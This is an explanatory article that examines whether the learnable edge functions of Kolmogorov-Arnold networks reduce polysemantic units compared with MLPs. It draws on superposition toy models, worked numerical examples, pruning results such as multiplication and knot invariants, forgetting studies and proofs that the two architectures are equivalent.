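# Do the learnable edge functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks reduce polysemanticity?

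## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, polysemantic units and superposition

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network that applies a learned function of one variable on each connection and only sums the results at its nodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in its present, many-layered form in *KAN*, as an alternative to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the standard network in which every unit applies one fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Part of the appeal was that a function of one variable can be plotted as a curve, so a person might hope to read a trained KAN one connection at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists KANs among the methods that try to build interpretability into a network from the start.

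Ordinary networks are hard to interpret unit by unit because many units are polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Learned edge functions might remove this problem, or they might only move the mixing from the activation functions to the sums. No published study seems to have measured polysemanticity in a KAN directly, so any answer has to rest on the mathematics of the two architectures and on indirect evidence.

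### An MLP layer and a KAN layer

Write x(l, i) for the value of unit i in layer l. An MLP layer computes

x(l+1, j) = σ( Σᵢ w(l, j, i) · x(l, i) + b(l, j) )

Each weight w is a single number, b is a constant offset (the bias), and σ is a nonlinear function that the designer fixes before training and that every unit shares. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A KAN layer computes

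x(l+1, j) = Σᵢ φ(l, j, i)(x(l, i))

Here φ(l, j, i) is the edge function on the connection from node i to node j. It replaces the weight, and training changes its shape. The nodes "perform only summation" (*Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, 2026).

An MLP unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the total, while a KAN applies a separate learned function to each input and then adds the results. An MLP unit also sends the same output to every unit in the next layer, where only the weights differ, whereas a KAN node sends out its sum and each outgoing connection applies its own learned function to it. The same node value can therefore pass through an increasing linear function on the way to one node and a wave-shaped function on the way to another.

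Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold on writing functions of many variables using one-variable functions and addition. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the theorem inspired the design but did not determine it.

### What an edge function consists of

Liu and colleagues build each edge function from two parts:

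φ(x) = w_b · silu(x) + w_s · spline(x)

The first part is a fixed base curve, silu(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)), which stays near zero for large negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones. The second part, which determines most of the learned shape, is a weighted sum of B-splines, spline(x) = Σ c_m · B_m(x). Each B_m is a fixed bump that is nonzero only over a short stretch of the input range, so changing one coefficient c_m alters the curve only in that stretch. Training adjusts the coefficients and the two scale factors. Before training, the spline part is close to zero, so every edge starts out as roughly a scaled SiLU.

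The grid size G is the number of intervals in the spline's input range. With polynomial pieces of degree k (usually 3), the spline has G + k bumps, each with a coefficient to learn, so a cubic spline on five intervals has eight. A larger G gives more and narrower bumps, which allow a more complicated curve. By a standard property of B-splines, the spline part can switch between rising and falling at most G + k − 2 times, or six times in the same example. Node values drift during training, so the method shifts the grid, and with it the input range, to follow them.

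This flexibility requires more parameters. A KAN with L layers of N nodes needs on the order of N²L(G + k) parameters, compared with N²L for an MLP of the same shape. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs usually need a much smaller N than MLPs do.

They also fitted the function exp(sin(πx) + y²) from 1,000 samples, using a KAN with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, and refined the grid in stages from 3 points to 1,000. The training error dropped faster after each refinement except the last. The error on fresh data fell at first, reached its minimum at a grid size of about 50, and then rose. That minimum is near a grid size of 67, where this network, with its 15 edges, has as many parameters as there are samples. Grid size thus limits what an edge function can express, but past some point a finer grid makes the network fit the sample instead of the function behind it.

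B-splines are one of many options for the edge functions. Noorizadegan and colleagues review variants that keep the same architecture but use Chebyshev polynomials, Gaussian functions, Fourier terms or wavelets.

### One small layer in numbers

This example uses a layer with two inputs and one node. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the splines are straight-line (k = 1) on the range from −1 to 1, with a grid size of 2. The grid points are −1, 0 and 1, and each edge has three triangular bumps, one peaking at each grid point, so each coefficient is the height of the curve at its grid point. The example leaves out the SiLU base for now and sets w_s to 1.

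Give the first edge the coefficients 1, 0, 1. Its curve is a V, the absolute value of x₁. Give the second edge the coefficients 0, 0, 2. Its curve is flat at zero for negative x₂ and climbs with slope 2 for positive x₂. For the input x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = 0.25 the node value is

0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

Adding the SiLU base to the first edge with weight 1 would contribute silu(−0.5), about −0.19, and bring the node to 0.81.

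The V-shaped edge illustrates an advantage of KANs, which can compute an absolute value with one edge where a ReLU network needs two units, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the node still sums its edges' outputs, so different inputs can produce the same value. Without the SiLU base, the inputs (1, −0.7) and (0, 0.5) also give exactly 1.0, with (1, −0.7) acting entirely through the first edge and (0, 0.5) entirely through the second. A plot of either edge function shows what its own input contributes. The next layer receives only the total, however, and no later edge function can recover from the number 1.0 which input produced it.

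### Features and polysemantic units

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is negative in tone". This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three versions of it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the starting point for most later work on the subject. The first counts any function of the input, so "cat plus car" is a feature just as "cat" and "car" are, even though it looks like a mixture of the two. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered that people have not, such as a chemical structure useful for predicting how proteins fold. They use the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but they concede that it is slightly circular and do not insist on it.

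A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Elhage and colleagues report that it seems rare for neurons in large language models to correspond to clean features.

How polysemantic a unit appears depends on the observer's list of features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes neurons in a language model that are active both when "bank" means a financial institution and when it means the side of a river. Standard metrics count these neurons as shared between two concepts, but most of them encode a single feature, the word form, which is the same in both cases. Labeling KAN nodes by the inputs that activate them most strongly can lead to the same error.

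### The toy model of superposition

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions and tolerating some interference. (In the mathematics from which KANs descend, the word means something quite different, the nesting of functions inside one another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, exclude KANs from their search along with quantum superposition.)

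Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. They generate artificial inputs with n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1; each also has an importance Iᵢ. The network compresses the n feature values x into a smaller number m of hidden values, and then tries to rebuild them:

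h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden space. Training minimises the sum of the squared reconstruction errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and the overlap has a cost. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout for feature i is

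‖Wᵢ‖² · xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) · xⱼ

The sum on the right is interference: other features leaking into the readout of this one in proportion to the overlap.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. With weights 1 and −1, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The second readout is pure interference, which ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers both values from a single number. The scheme fails when both features are present. With values 0.8 and 0.6, h is 0.2 and the network outputs 0.2 and 0. How much this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is independently present 1 percent of the time, then when one is present, the other is also present only 1 percent of the time.

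Shi and colleagues report that as two features sharing a dimension grow sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Recovering both features accurately therefore requires a nonlinear decoder.

The same tradeoff appears during training in Elhage and colleagues' example with five features in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five as a regular pentagon. In a pentagon of unit-length directions, a fully active feature leaks about 0.31 into each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 into each of the two others. ReLU removes the negative leakage on its own. Removing the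 positive leakage requires a negative bias, which pushes small values below zero, and the network lengthens the feature directions to make up for what the bias subtracts from the true signal.

For a network without the ReLU, the loss has roughly the form

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap between them. Representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers this loss. With the ReLU and one fully active feature at a time, the overlap penalty becomes ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero when the overlap is negative or small enough for the bias to cancel, so superposition becomes worthwhile.

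These are tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from them to real networks. In a comment published alongside the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported repeating the experiments. He found that the conditions under which superposition appears look quite different depending on the activation function, and that some functions seem to induce more polysemanticity than others. A KAN learns its nonlinear functions, so it could in principle end up with either more polysemanticity or less.

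### Privileged basis

In the toy model above, nothing ties a feature to a single coordinate of h. Rotating the hidden space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the outputs unchanged, because the rotation cancels in WᵀW. It therefore makes little sense to ask what any single coordinate stands for. A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture treats specially, so that features have a reason to line up with single units. It usually arises when a nonlinear function is applied to each coordinate separately, because a rotation before such a function no longer cancels after it. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis.

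"Toy Models of Superposition" tests how strongly a ReLU on the hidden layer encourages features to align with individual neurons, using networks with ten features and five hidden neurons. When features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. As sparsity rose, more neurons became polysemantic, and at some levels both kinds existed in the same network. A privileged basis therefore makes monosemantic units possible, and likely in some regimes, but does not guarantee them.

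The nodes of a KAN also meet the condition. Each outgoing edge function takes the value of only one node, and undoing a rotation of the node values would in general require functions of several variables, which the architecture lacks. The exception is a layer whose outgoing edge functions are all straight lines, where the coordinates are as arbitrary as in the first toy model.

### Polysemantic units without superposition, and the reverse

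Superposition is one explanation of polysemantic neurons, and people often treat the two as the same thing. They come apart in both directions.

Suppose a layer has two units and represents two features, a and b. One unit holds a + b and the other holds a − b. Both units are polysemantic because each responds to both features. The features lie in perpendicular directions, so half the sum of the unit values is exactly a, and half the difference is exactly b. The layer has enough dimensions for both features, and they don't interfere with each other, although neither is aligned with a single unit. Elhage and colleagues note that every neuron in a population can take part in every representation even when there are no more features than dimensions. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features and whether a decoder can recover them, without reference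 to neurons.

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons only in a space that has no neurons in the strict sense, such as the space of word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. Embeddings can hold more features than dimensions, but their individual coordinates are arbitrary. In a layer with a privileged basis, superposition makes polysemantic units unavoidable. Every represented feature must affect at least one unit, so if there are more features than units, some unit must respond to more than one feature.

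A KAN layer in which every node is monosemantic cannot be in superposition, but a layer with polysemantic nodes may or may not be. If the features are simply not aligned with the nodes, a change of coordinates separates them. This does not work for features in superposition, so researchers usually turn to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

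### Where a KAN could mix features

In a KAN, several features could share an edge, a node, or the vector formed by all the nodes in a layer.

An edge function takes one number as input. In the first layer, that number is an input variable, such as a temperature or the brightness of a pixel, and the function's curve shows how the network uses it. In deeper layers, the number is the value of a node, which is a sum of edge function outputs from the previous layer. If that node represents several features, the edge function can respond to several features too, and the horizontal axis of its plot will not correspond to any single one.

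A node adds the outputs of its incoming edges, so different inputs can give it the same value. In the worked example, three different inputs all produced 1.0. This mixing can happen however simple the individual curves are.

A layer's activation vector can represent more features than the layer has nodes. Each feature is then spread over several nodes, in a direction that overlaps with those of other features. A plot of a single edge would not reveal this, because the pattern exists only across nodes.

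Liu and colleagues changed only the edges of the architecture. The question is whether training that can freely shape every edge function produces nodes that each represent one feature. The individual curves might instead become readable while unrelated features still share nodes and overlap in the layer's vector.

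## The case that edge functions reduce polysemanticity

The most explicit claim that KANs have fewer polysemantic units comes from Fabian Ruehle of Northeastern University, a co-author of the original KAN paper. The announcement of his talk *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* lists three advantages over ordinary networks: fewer parameters overall, parameter changes that stay within local regions, and "less polysemantic neurons". Ruehle repeats the phrase in the outline of his slides for *Interpretable AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), but the slides mostly concern accuracy and formula recovery, and contain no measurement of polysemanticity or argument about it. Harvey, Ruehle and colleagues take formula recovery further in *Symbolic Regression with Multimodal Large Language Models and Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, where they show a language model the plot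 of a one-variable function and ask it to propose a formula.

Other proponents argue that KANs are interpretable in general. Ziming Liu, the first author of the KAN paper, describes them in the abstract of *Towards Unification of Artificial Intelligence and Science* as "more aligned with symbolic representations than MLPs". *LabelKAN* (2026), a study of bird communities, attributes their interpretability partly to their smaller size and partly to people being able to see the spline applied to each input. Neither point is specifically about what a node stands for. An argument about nodes could start from Liu and colleagues' claim that MLPs are very inefficient at approximating curves such as sines and exponentials.

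### One curve on many units, many features on one unit

Suppose a network has to compute x² for x between −1 and 1. An MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units can only produce a curve made of straight pieces, and each unit adds one bend. Ten pieces of equal width, joined at points on the parabola, need ten units and miss the true curve by at most 0.01. With n pieces the largest error is 1/n², so cutting the error tenfold takes roughly three times as many units. A KAN can compute x² exactly on one edge, because a cubic spline can reproduce a parabola.

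A typical unit among the ten computes ReLU(x − 0.2), and only the weighted sum of all ten represents x squared. This is fragmentation, the spreading of one function over many units. Liu and colleagues distinguish a network's external degrees of freedom (how its nodes connect) from its internal ones (the grid points inside each edge function). An MLP has only external degrees of freedom, so it has to build curves by combining units.

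Fragmentation and polysemanticity are different properties. All ten units in the example respond only to x, so they are monosemantic by the usual definition, even though each one means little by itself. Conversely, a KAN node that receives x² on one edge and y³ on another, where y is unrelated to x, is polysemantic even though neither curve is fragmented.

A shortage of hidden units connects the two problems. Suppose the MLP must also square y. With twenty hidden units, it can use ten for each variable. With twelve, it must either approximate the curves more crudely or use some units for both variables, for example by computing ReLU(x + y − 0.2) and using other units to cancel the unwanted part. A KAN needs only one edge for each curve, and the edge from x takes no capacity away from the edge from y. Edge functions therefore remove one reason to share units, and this is the best available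 mechanism for Ruehle's claim.

How much edge functions help depends on how many nodes the KAN has. If edge functions reduce the number of nodes a task needs and the layer keeps its width, each feature has more room. But proponents also value KANs for being narrow. *An Interpretable AI Framework to Disentangle Self-Interacting and Cold Dark Matter* (2025) says that KANs reach the same accuracy with fewer nodes and parameters and are more interpretable as a result. Removing as many nodes as the task no longer needs eliminates the extra room, and removing more makes features more likely to share nodes than before.

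The curve on a single edge can also be hard to read. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) points out that one-variable functions can be very complex, with many pieces that rise and fall. In that case, the complexity has moved from a group of units into a single curve.

### Multiplication, edge by edge

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to multiply two numbers. It began with the shape [2,5,1], meaning two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, and pruning after training with a sparsity penalty reduced it to [2,2,1]. The remaining edges were straight lines and parabolas, and the network computed the product through the identity

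2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²)

Call the hidden nodes A and B. Apart from scalings and shifts that cancel, the six edges do the following:

| Edge | Function | Output at x = 0.5, y = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x to A | x | 0.5 |
| y to A | y | −0.4 |
| x to B | x² | 0.25 |
| y to B | y² | 0.16 |
| A to output | A²/2 | 0.005 |
| B to output | −B/2 | −0.205 |

Node A holds 0.1, node B holds 0.41, and the output is −0.2, the product of the two inputs. An MLP with ReLU units would have to approximate each of the three parabolas with a series of straight segments. The example is therefore good evidence that edge functions eliminate fragmentation.

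Whether A and B are monosemantic is harder to say. Both respond to x and y, so both are mixtures if x and y are the features. But if x + y and x² + y² are features in their own right, each node holds exactly one. The three definitions of a feature that Elhage and colleagues considered give different answers. If any function of the input counts, both nodes are trivially monosemantic. If a feature must be a property people can understand, the answer depends on what x and y represent. For example, x² + y² is the squared distance from the origin if x and y are the coordinates of a point, but it has no obvious meaning if x is a temperature and y a price.

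Their preferred definition asks whether a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit to the property. Here the existence of other solutions counts against A and B. Liu and colleagues also give a [2,2,1] KAN that they constructed by hand from the identity

4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)²

Its hidden nodes hold x + y and x − y, the same arrangement as the standard example of polysemantic units without superposition. For positive inputs, *Kolmogorov--Arnold networks in molecular dynamics* (2024) writes the product as exp(log x + log y), which needs only one hidden node. That node holds log(xy), the product on a logarithmic scale, and is monosemantic by any reasonable standard. The same architecture can thus compute the same function with either monosemantic nodes or nodes that look like mixtures, and the edge functions alone do not determine which solution training finds.

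Two other examples from the KAN paper better support the proponents' case. For the division of positive numbers, pruning left a [2,1,1] network that computes exp(log x − log y), whose only hidden node holds the logarithm of the ratio. For the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), pruning a [4,3,3,1] network left [4,2,1,1], the shape Liu and colleagues expected. In that solution one node holds x₁ − x₂, another holds x₃ − x₄, and the two pairs stay separate until a node in the next layer adds the squares of these differences.

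A third case, the addition of velocities in relativity, is less clear. Two velocities u and v (as fractions of the speed of light) combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues expected to need five layers for this formula, but pruned KANs needed only two. They explain the smaller depth with rapidity, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of a velocity, because rapidities add. A node holding total rapidity would be monosemantic without anyone having designed it. But that solution requires one hidden node, and the pruned networks they report have two, so the networks may not have computed rapidity. Liu and colleagues also warn that very small KANs can make interpretability "subtle", because information is "squashed" into a smaller space than people are comfortable with.

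### The knot-theory result

The best-known scientific example in the KAN paper concerns knots, closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is deformed. A Google DeepMind team had trained an MLP to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others, and used the network to find a new theorem. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with a single hidden node on the same problem.

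| Network | Shape | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP | 4 layers, width 300 | about 300,000 | 78.0% |
| KAN (grid size 3, cubic splines) | [17,1,14] | about 200 | 81.6% |

The KAN has 31 edges with six spline coefficients each. Stronger edges appear darker in its diagram, so a reader can see that the real part of the meridional translation matters most, and its imaginary part and the longitudinal translation matter less. A second KAN that received only these three invariants still reached 78.2 percent accuracy. DeepMind's team had identified the same three with a separate attribution method, but found the imaginary part more important than the real part. When Liu and colleagues tested each part alone, the real part gave 65.0 percent accuracy and the imaginary part 43.8 percent.

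The comparison soon became much weaker evidence about parameter counts. Liu and colleagues report in a caption in their paper that a group at Georgia Tech found an MLP with only 60 parameters that reaches 80 percent. That result is unpublished, but it suggests that DeepMind's network was far larger than the problem required and that a small MLP can do nearly as well as the KAN. In general, KANs have fewer parameters than the MLPs they replace only if they are much narrower. *Less is More in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, by Wadhwa, Sharma and colleagues, describes the collection of parameters that separate edge functions require as "prohibitively large".

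The knot network gives even less information about polysemanticity. It has only one hidden node, so different features cannot occupy different nodes. The node sums the contributions of all 17 invariants, and all 14 output edges take that sum as input. The most natural interpretation is that the node holds a score that tracks the signature, which would make it monosemantic. But the network is trained to predict only one property of each knot, so nothing pushes a second, unrelated feature into the node. The diagram does show clearly which inputs matter and how each one enters the sum.

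Readable curves did not automatically lead to a simple formula either. DeepMind's mathematicians had found a short ratio of the three quantities that predicts the signature with 83.1 percent accuracy. The formula that Liu and colleagues extracted from a [3,2,1] KAN reached 84.0 percent, but it is a long expression of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. They got close to the mathematicians' formula only after assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials.

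### Local parameter changes and forgetting

Ruehle's third advantage, local parameter changes, comes from the splines. Each coefficient shapes only a short stretch of its curve, so training on an example in one stretch doesn't change the coefficients for distant stretches. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on a curve with five separate peaks, using the data around one peak at a time. The KAN kept the earlier peaks as it learned new ones, while the MLP lost them, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

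That task has one input and one output, which a single spline can handle. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method carries over to high-dimensional problems, where "local" is hard to define. The standard edge function is also only partly local, because changing the weight of its SiLU base alters the curve almost everywhere.

Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They define forgetting on a task as the rise in its loss between the end of training on that task and the end of training on all later ones. Their theory relates forgetting to the overlap between two tasks, measured for each edge function as the length of the input range where its output is nonzero on both. If no edge has any overlap, the earlier task suffers no forgetting. Otherwise, their upper bound on forgetting grows in proportion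 to the largest overlap. The SiLU base matters here too, because it is nonzero at every input except zero, so an edge function that uses it will rarely meet the no-overlap condition.

In the simplest experiment, a [3,2,2] KAN learned binary addition in five stages, first adding one, then two, and so on up to five. It forgot almost nothing. However, all five stages follow the same rule for adding bits and carrying, so the loss on the later stages had already dropped during the first. The KAN therefore had little new to learn that could have overwritten what it already knew. On decimal addition, a harder test, the networks clearly forgot earlier stages. A finer grid reduced this forgetting, as the locality argument predicts. After three more stages of training, forgetting of the second stage was 0.67 at grid size 10 and 0.44 at grid size 20.

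Results on images were mixed. Rahman and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small transformer with KAN layers and compared it with an MLP version that also had a standard safeguard against forgetting. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the KAN version usually retained more. With up to eight training images per task, it kept 100 percent accuracy on the first of two tasks, while the MLP version dropped to about 80 percent. On the more complex Tiny-ImageNet, the MLP version retained more.

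They also used KANs as adapters, small trainable additions to an otherwise frozen model, to edit facts in two Llama 2 language models. At the larger of two adapter sizes, the KAN adapter was more accurate than the MLP adapter on earlier edits after five rounds in 13 of 16 comparisons. At the smaller size, it was more accurate in 9 of 16, but had more than nine times as many trainable parameters as the MLP adapter.

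Rahman and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways the data can vary. Their experiments support this better than their derivation does. The derived bound contains a radius r raised to the sum of two tasks' dimensions, and this term grows with dimension only if r is greater than 1. The measurements fit an exponential trend, but the researchers estimate dimension crudely, from image size and the number of brightness levels or colours kept.

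Forgetting is at best an indirect sign of polysemanticity. If each task had its own nodes and edges, training on a new task would leave the old ones intact, so heavy forgetting on complex data suggests that tasks share edges there. Low forgetting does not imply that each task has its own nodes, because locality could let two tasks use separate stretches of the same node's range without disturbing each other's coefficients. Rahman and colleagues even propose that future KANs might deliberately store several tasks in overlapping ranges and separate them with a decoder.

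### Few inputs, and all of them named

The demonstrations of interpretability all use named inputs with known meanings, so the horizontal axis of every first-layer plot has a label. Most have between two and 17 inputs. Language models have no such list of inputs. They can also have many edges to examine: Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, had 884,736 in a KAN of only ten million parameters.

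Proponents can reply that if the inputs have names and the first-layer edges are readable, a person may be able to name the first-layer nodes, and those names then label the axes of the next layer's plots. The distance example works this way, going from coordinates to differences to a sum of squares. The naming can continue through later layers only as long as each node stands for something a person can name, which is the point in dispute. Liu and colleagues also limit their claims to small-scale scientific tasks, where named inputs are normal.

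The small number of inputs also complicates the comparison with MLPs. Superposition is useful when features are sparse and outnumber the units, but the multiplication task has only two features, and both are present in every example. An MLP with enough units would also gain little from superposition there, so monosemantic nodes in a KAN trained on such a task would not show that the edge functions had made them monosemantic.

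The KAN paper comes closest to testing unrelated features with an artificial data set of six variables. The first three are linked by x₃ = exp(sin(x₁) + x₂²), the next two by x₅ = x₄³, and the sixth is independent of the rest. Liu and colleagues trained KANs to tell real data from shuffled data, which a network can do by detecting either relation. With one random seed the network revealed the relation among the first three variables, and with another the relation between the next two. Because each network could succeed with only one relation, the experiment doesn't show how a KAN arranges its nodes when it has to represent two unrelated relations at once.

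## The case that polysemanticity moves to the summing nodes

Vikas Dhiman, who reviewed the KAN paper, argues that KANs are simply MLPs with a spline basis as their activation function. He adds that MLPs also have learnable activation functions, depending on what counts as an activation function, and that the paper barely uses the theorem it is named after. He also argues that the number of parameters KANs need grows steeply with the number of inputs, or that if KANs avoid this growth, MLPs do too. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later proved much of this last claim by showing that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the number of spline coefficients in a KAN without the SiLU base must grow at least exponentially with the number of inputs.

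If KANs are equivalent to MLPs, features should mix in them much as they do in MLPs, at the nodes that sum their inputs. How far this follows depends on the exact sense in which the two architectures are equivalent.

### An MLP neuron rewritten as a KAN node

*Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* includes a short proof that every MLP with one hidden layer is also a KAN. Such an MLP computes

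G(x) = Σₖ cₖ · σ(wₖ · x + bₖ)

where wₖ holds the input weights of neuron k, bₖ is its bias and cₖ its output weight. A KAN with the same number of hidden nodes computes the same function if its edges are

inner edges: ψₖⱼ(t) = wₖⱼ · t + βₖⱼ

outer edges: φₖ(t) = cₖ · σ(t)

and the constants βₖⱼ going into node k add up to bₖ. The inner edges are straight lines, and the outer edges are rescaled copies of one activation function. Node k holds exactly the number that neuron k computes before its activation. Conversely, a one-hidden-layer KAN restricted to edges of these two kinds is always an MLP.

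Suppose two inputs measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly an image suggests a cat and how strongly it suggests a car. An MLP neuron adds them with weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5:

ReLU(cat + car − 0.5)

In the KAN version, one edge outputs cat − 0.25, the other outputs car − 0.25, and the node adds them to get cat + car − 0.5. The node's value is 0.5 for a clear cat with no car, a clear car with no cat, or an image where cat and car are both 0.5. The node is therefore as polysemantic as the neuron it replaced, even though both edge plots are easy to read, being straight lines with slope 1.

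Anyone who looks at the plots can see that the node adds "cat" to "car", because both inputs have labels. A proponent could cite this in the KAN's defense, but the MLP's weights of 1 and 1 show the same mixture, so the KAN offers no advantage in this case. In deeper layers, where the inputs have no labels, neither the plots nor the weights show what is being mixed.

The construction extends to deep networks. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* shows that every ReLU network has an exact KAN counterpart, which can have the same depth. The conversion merges each activation with the weight that follows it, so a hidden edge computes w · ReLU(t) plus a constant. Any trained ReLU network with polysemantic neurons therefore corresponds to a KAN whose edges are each a straight line or a line with one bend, and whose nodes each hold the pre-activation value of one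 of those neurons.

The standard KAN is even closer to an MLP at the start of training, when each edge is roughly a scaled SiLU. Summing scaled SiLUs is equivalent to an MLP layer without biases that applies the activation before the weights instead of after them. Training can move a KAN away from this starting point, but the architecture does not force it to.

### What conversion costs

In *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024) worked out how large a KAN must be to represent a given MLP, and how large an MLP must be to represent a given KAN. Their MLPs use the activation max(0, x)ᵏ, which is ReLU when k is 1, and their KANs use splines of degree k.

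| Conversion | Width after | Depth after | Order of parameters after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of width W and depth L to KAN | W | at most 2L | W²L |
| KAN of width W, depth L and grid size G to MLP | (G + 2k + 1)W² | at most 2L | G²W⁴L |

Converting an MLP to a KAN requires a grid size of only 2, because each edge needs at most one bend. The depth can double because Wang and colleagues use separate KAN layers for the weighted sums and the activations instead of merging them.

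Converting a KAN to an MLP works only for KANs without the SiLU base, since no combination of these activations reproduces SiLU exactly. The original KAN has on the order of GW²L parameters, and the MLP needs about GW² times as many. If the MLP has only one hidden layer for each KAN layer, and every edge has its own grid, the width in the table is the smallest possible. Wang and colleagues do not know whether a deeper MLP could do better. The parameter count also includes zero weights, and Ni and colleagues point to another construction that keeps the number of nonzero parameters the same.

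Converting a KAN to an MLP makes the network larger, which gives proponents a fair point about efficiency, but it does not separate any features. In a KAN with five nodes per layer and cubic splines on five intervals, each edge becomes 12 MLP units, one for each point of the extended grid, so a layer with 25 edges becomes 300 units. Each unit takes a single node's value as its input. If one node holds cat + car − 0.5, its five outgoing edges become 60 units, and all 60 can respond to both cats and cars. Two neighbouring layers of 300 units are joined by up to 90,000 weights, but everything that passes between them still goes through five sums, so the weight matrix has rank at most five and the MLP has the same bottleneck as the KAN.

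### A fixed expansion followed by a linear map

The other equivalence concerns a single layer and makes Dhiman's description precise. Southworth, Actor and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel Training for Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, start by writing each edge function as a weighted sum of fixed bumps. A KAN layer without the SiLU base then computes

x(l+1, q) = Σₚ Σᵢ W̃(q, p, i) · Bᵢ(x(l, p))

In this formula, the layer first expands each input x(l, p) into several fixed responses, one per bump, and then applies an ordinary matrix of learned weights to all the responses together. Training changes only the matrix, apart from shifts of the grid. Wang and colleagues likewise call a single KAN layer a linear model, meaning that its output is linear in its coefficients.

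Southworth and colleagues then replace the bumps with shifted ReLUs, or powers of ReLU for splines of higher degree. Both sets of functions can form the same curves, so a fixed matrix converts the coefficients of one into those of the other. They call the result a multichannel MLP layer, in which each input passes through several activations with different fixed biases.

The small layer from the first section shows the conversion at work. Its V-shaped edge had the coefficients 1, 0 and 1 on bumps at −1, 0 and 1. Between −1 and 1, the same curve is

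ReLU(x₁ + 2) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + 1) + 2 · ReLU(x₁)

and the second edge is 2 · ReLU(x₂). For x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.25, the terms are 1.5, −1, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 1.0, the same node value as before. The learned curve has become a set of standard activations with learned weights, which supports Dhiman's remark that MLPs can learn activation functions too.

*Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* (Actor, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP layer, written with its activation first, as a KAN layer in which each input passes through only one ReLU, so all of that input's outgoing curves bend at the same point. A KAN layer gives each input several bends and lets every connection weight them differently. With the same number of nodes, the KAN layer can therefore compute more functions, but it has more parameters. In both layers, each node forms a weighted sum of responses.

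### More features than nodes

A larger layer might have 384 inputs and 384 nodes. Cubic splines with a grid size of 2 have five bumps, or basis functions, the number Alves and Vicente report for the grid-2 edges in their small language model. The SiLU base adds a sixth fixed response per input. SiLU prevents an exact conversion to ReLUs, but the layer can still be split into an expansion and a linear map. It expands its 384 inputs into 2,304 responses and then projects them onto 384 node values.

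The counting argument for ordinary networks also applies here. If the network represents more than 384 features as directions in the node vector, some of those directions must overlap, whatever shape the edge functions have. With 2,304 features and unit-length directions, the root-mean-square overlap would be at least about 0.047, by the Welch bound. At that minimum, a fully active feature would leak roughly 5 percent of its strength into a typical other feature. A network can easily tolerate interference of that size when few features are active at once, so training can favor overlap in a KAN for the same reason as in an MLP.

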